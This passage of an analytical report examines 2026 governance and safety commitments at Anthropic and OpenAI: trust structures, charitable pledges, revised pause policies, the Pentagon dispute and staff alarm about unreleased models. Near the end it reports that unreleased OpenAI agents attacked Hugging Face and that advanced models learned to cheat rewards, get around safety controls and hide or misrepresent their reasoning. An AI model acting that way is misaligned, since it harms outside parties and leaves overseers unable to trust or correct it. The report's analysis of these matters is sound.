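The Trust has power, but only if four directors and at least three trustees act together against people they depend on for information, at a company whose staff may have a say in who joins the board. In 2026, during a quiet period, the trustees let their majority lapse for months when restoring it required only an appointment. They may hesitate much longer before dismissing a founder. This gives critics a stronger argument than the old one that the Trust is powerless.

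The episode is weak evidence about how the trustees would behave in an emergency. Many boards take months to find a director and still act quickly in a crisis. The trustees have had little chance to show their independence, because they have not yet had a public dispute with the founders. Outsiders can only judge from the rules whether the trustees would win one, and the most important rules were not public in October.

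Gadinis argues, fairly, that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The company has built some of it, but outsiders cannot check how the parts fit together without seeing the trust agreement. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's contract setting out its safety committee's rights. However, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is public and gives an elected official regular access to the company's leaders, while Anthropic's trustees answer to no official in that way.

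### Who decides where the money goes

AP reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The company has put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. Those shares are 6.4% of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or 4.7% of the total when options and other promised shares are included. The company's valuation was $1.1 trillion on the smaller share count and $1.5 trillion on the larger.

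The founders' pledges are larger. Lichtenberg describes them as 80% of each founder's Anthropic shares and AP as 80% of their wealth, which is probably almost the same in practice. The seven founders hold about 240 million shares each, so they would give away about $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges and the fund together come to about $182 billion, slightly more than the $167 billion at which the OpenAI Foundation valued its holdings at the end of 2025.

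The founders can fulfill their pledge without giving up control. The Class F share is separate from their ordinary stock, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the controlling vote. This arrangement keeps large gifts from moving the company closer to control by outside investors. The OpenAI Foundation's special shares have much the same effect.

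Each founder decides which causes to support and when. The founders sold 23.65 million shares in the listing, worth almost $2 billion, but they may have to wait until as late as November 2027 to sell most of the rest.

The fund belongs to Anthropic, so the company's board presumably decides what the fund supports or who makes that choice. If so, the Trust can influence the grants through the four directors it elects, but its Class T share gives it no direct claim on the money. Neither the people the fund is supposed to benefit nor the investors whose stakes it dilutes have a vote on it.

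A fund that holds only Anthropic stock also has a financial interest in the company's decisions. If delaying a model for safety reasons cut the share price by 10%, the fund would lose about $7 billion that it could have spent on medicine or on defenses against AI's dangers. A director who wanted to release the model on time could then argue, sincerely or not, that the delay would hurt the poor. Anthropic could reduce the temptation to oppose such delays by letting the fund sell its shares steadily and hold other investments, as most large charities do. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same temptation.

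The two companies' gifts differ most in who could enforce them. The OpenAI Foundation holds its wealth as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court if it spends the money on non-charitable purposes. The Anthropic founders' 80% is a personal pledge. A founder who broke it would face embarrassment and might anger colleagues, but public officials would have no obvious way to enforce it.

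## Have the companies kept their promises when it was costly?

Documents that show who chooses a company's directors don't show whether its promises affect its conduct. A promise constrains a company only if keeping it changes what the company does and requires a sacrifice, such as lost sales or a delayed product. A company can also rewrite a promise before it requires a sacrifice, and the new wording then gives a rough idea of how much the company was willing to give up.

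OpenAI and Anthropic both gave something up in 2026, but mostly in ways that a shrewd company with no special mission might also have chosen. A sacrifice can protect both the public and the company's reputation, and outsiders may not be able to tell which the company cared about more.

### OpenAI's mission statements

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission descriptions in the yearly tax returns that OpenAI filed as an American charity for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", to share its plans openly, and to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2018 it dropped the sentence about sharing its plans. By 2021 it aimed to develop safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added that its AI would be one that "safely benefits humanity". For 2024 it replaced all of this with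 its current one-sentence mission.

Most critics noticed that "safely" had been dropped from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that the word had been in every earlier return, but the texts she reproduces contain it only for 2022 and 2023. All the earlier returns mentioned safe AI in some form, so this mistake does not invalidate the criticism. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal", and the return only summarizes its legal mission.

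The deleted phrase about financial return is more revealing. It did not stop OpenAI from taking on profit-seeking investors in 2019, and OpenAI kept it in its tax returns for another five years. By then the phrase had long since stopped describing the business, so deleting it made the description more accurate.

### The promise to stop and assist

In April 2026 Altman published five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the Charter's stop-and-assist clause and its sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. The closest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could do that and still compete with its rivals.

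Altman also promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain the two omissions. He could reply that nothing has changed, because OpenAI still publishes the Charter, as its agreement with California requires. But OpenAI now has two sets of principles on its website and has not said which it would follow if they conflicted.

The clause applies only if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company planned to settle the details case by case and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

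Nobody can say when OpenAI would have to stop competing with a rival. The Charter does not name anyone to estimate the rival's chance of building AGI, and the estimate depends heavily on what counts as AGI. Suppose two analysts at OpenAI assess the same rival. One takes "most economically valuable work" in the Charter's definition to mean work done at a computer and puts the chance at 70%. The other includes nursing and construction and puts it at 10%. Both apply the definition honestly, but only the first would tell OpenAI to stop competing.

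OpenAI's own forecasts leave it unclear whether a competitor has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. If Altman was right to expect AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026, a close competitor such as Anthropic very probably does. But in June Altman and Pachocki forecast only that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which suggests slower progress.

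OpenAI could also accept the higher estimate and still keep competing. If it gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI and itself 65%, it could argue that the rival was not going to succeed "before we do". Companies in a close race tend to believe they are at least level with their rivals, so the clause might never apply. Honoring the clause would mean giving up the business OpenAI exists to build, which makes it the most expensive promise either company has made. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met the conditions.

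### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a comparable promise. The first version, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

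The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To comply with it, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it adopted a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable.

Anthropic also loosened some rules as they began to constrain it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards took effect, it decided that they need not protect its models from sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection. Both changes have sensible explanations, though a company will nearly always find one when it revises its own rules.

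The 2026 rewrite made a much larger change by removing the commitment to pause. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also said it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies might have shown that the risk was high, but they took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Anthropic also thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

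That last reason weakens Anthropic's case. A promise to stop unless the safeguards are ready matters most when nobody knows how to build them. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves credit for not doing so. But it withdrew the promise once it saw that keeping it might require a long pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, so it is more accurate to say the company withdrew the commitment before having to make sacrifices to keep it.

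Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and it must match those measures before continuing.

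Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would lose the most by slowing down. Anthropic can defend this limit, because a pause by a company with a long lead is more likely to reduce the danger. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

Under the new policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. But if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals' models pose much the same danger, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a rare case in which the trustees can refuse something without going through the directors they elect. This power is less secure than their right to choose directors, because Anthropic's board need only consult the trustees before changing the policy.

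In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic's registration statement the next month was more guarded. Mowshowitz reads it as a refusal to slow down unilaterally, except by admitting outside evaluators. He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research.

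In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the technology blogger Trent (2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks a slowdown would protect the leading companies' position. He notes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Either a shared commercial interest or shared fear could explain this. Agreeing also required little of them, since none had to slow down unless the others did.

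### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic did keep a different promise when it was costly. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

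In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. On the same day, Anthropic published the policy without its commitment to pause, which it had given up because of competition. On 26 February it refused Hegseth's demand and so kept a different promise, against the wishes of its own government.

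The Trump administration told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic (Urwin, 2026). In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defense contractors also could not use Claude for Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune (2026)). A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's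 view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. In November, Morse (2026) thought the full appeals court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The $200 million contract was a small part of the cost, equal to about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company also risked losing sales to other agencies and to defense contractors, and in February it could not know how far the government would go.

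Amodei attributed the refusal to concern that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The refusal also suited Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer, and the company might have lost some of the researchers it most needed if it had given way. This commercial explanation is possible but less convincing than in the other cases, because a company thinking only of profit would have had good reason not to defy its own government. The decision is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's claim that the leading developers settle any tension in favor of financial interest.

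Anthropic's mission is to benefit humanity, but its rule against mass surveillance protected only Americans, about 4% of the world's people.

The Pentagon replied that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency (S&P Global). Critics who deny that a company may appoint itself humanity's trustee have some reason to agree, since Hegseth serves an elected president. But a company that declines to sell something for a particular use does not rule over anyone, as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. The criticism would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only possible supplier.

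The Trust had no known part in the refusal, and its appointees did not yet have a majority on Anthropic's board. The episode is therefore better evidence about Amodei and his co-founders than about the structure meant to keep them to the mission.

OpenAI has its own Pentagon contract. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power too much. Because the contract brings in money, it could show that OpenAI kept this promise at a cost only if OpenAI risked losing the deal by insisting on limits. A fair comparison with Anthropic requires knowing whether OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic refused and, if so, what other protections it obtained.

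OpenAI could defend accepting the military contract by arguing that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. It could also have accepted the contract to win a large customer while a rival was out of favor. If the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed the contract, the committee's reasons would help show which explanation is right.

### The restricted Mythos model

Anthropic also restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the company. Amodei calls it the clearest example of the danger that advanced models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic gave up potential sales to the customers it turned away.

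A company concerned only with profit might also have restricted the release of Mythos. If criminals had used the model to break into a bank, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably harsher regulation. A restricted release also advertises how powerful a model is and helps a developer that is short of computing power. To distinguish these motives from caution, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic refused customers it had the capacity to serve, and what safety evidence it wanted before selling to more customers.

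There is no public sign that the Trust asked for the restriction. OpenAI's nonprofit has a better record on this because its safety committee formally requested two delays, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company lost by them.

### OpenAI's slower training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing some of its most advanced training. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI said it wanted time to improve its monitoring, train models to stay responsive to human oversight, and make its testing environments more secure.

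The pause applied only to the largest training run, while smaller runs and sales continued. In the same newsletter, OpenAI announced that it would bring advertising in ChatGPT to 31 more European markets and had joined a huge data center project in Ohio. Some of the idle computing power could presumably do other work, so OpenAI mainly lost time. How much time depends on how long the largest run stayed on hold, and OpenAI gave no end date.

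OpenAI also had practical reasons to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause. Any business would want to repair its systems after that, especially with California's attorney general investigating. These reasons explain a two-week pause very well, but they don't explain as well why the company kept its largest run on hold afterward, if it could have safely resumed it.

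OpenAI's announcement did not mention the Foundation or its safety committee. If the committee had demanded the pause, that would be the best available evidence that the nonprofit can control a model before its release, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publicize it. The omission suggests, but does not prove, that management made the decision.

### Staff alarm in November 2026

The next costly choice for Anthropic and OpenAI may concern models they have not released. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

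The sources described two main dangers. First, models trained by trial and error become better at cheating to earn rewards, which can include getting around safety controls. Second, researchers used to rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning.

Several employees said their executives were out of touch with these risks, and sources feared that the executives would choose profits over safety. It is unclear from anonymous interviews how many colleagues agree. But the staff's fears are hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because withholding a company's best products, as these people want, could lower the value of their own shares. At Anthropic, those shares average about $44 million per employee, based on NPR's figures.

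The companies might benefit from the story, since a model too powerful to release sounds impressive to investors, and Mills published her report five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is a second case of Anthropic slowing its own work, but outsiders cannot estimate what it cost without knowing how long it lasted or what prompted it. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, mentioned the Trust or the Foundation.

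Some insiders favor keeping the most advanced models inside the companies. That would sacrifice revenue, but Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that it would not remove the danger, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. It could also give the companies an advantage over everyone else. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that kept such a system for itself would give up sales but gain power, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to resist concentrating power in a few hands.

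Employees are among the few people who could tell whether executives were holding a model back for safety or for advantage. Anthropic's policy lets them report suspected violations anonymously and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 the company stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to its full Risk Reports. It now guarantees the full reports to at least 200 people and gives other cleared staff a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said it needs to protect highly sensitive information as it grows, which is reasonable, but fewer employees can now check the company's complete argument for going ahead.
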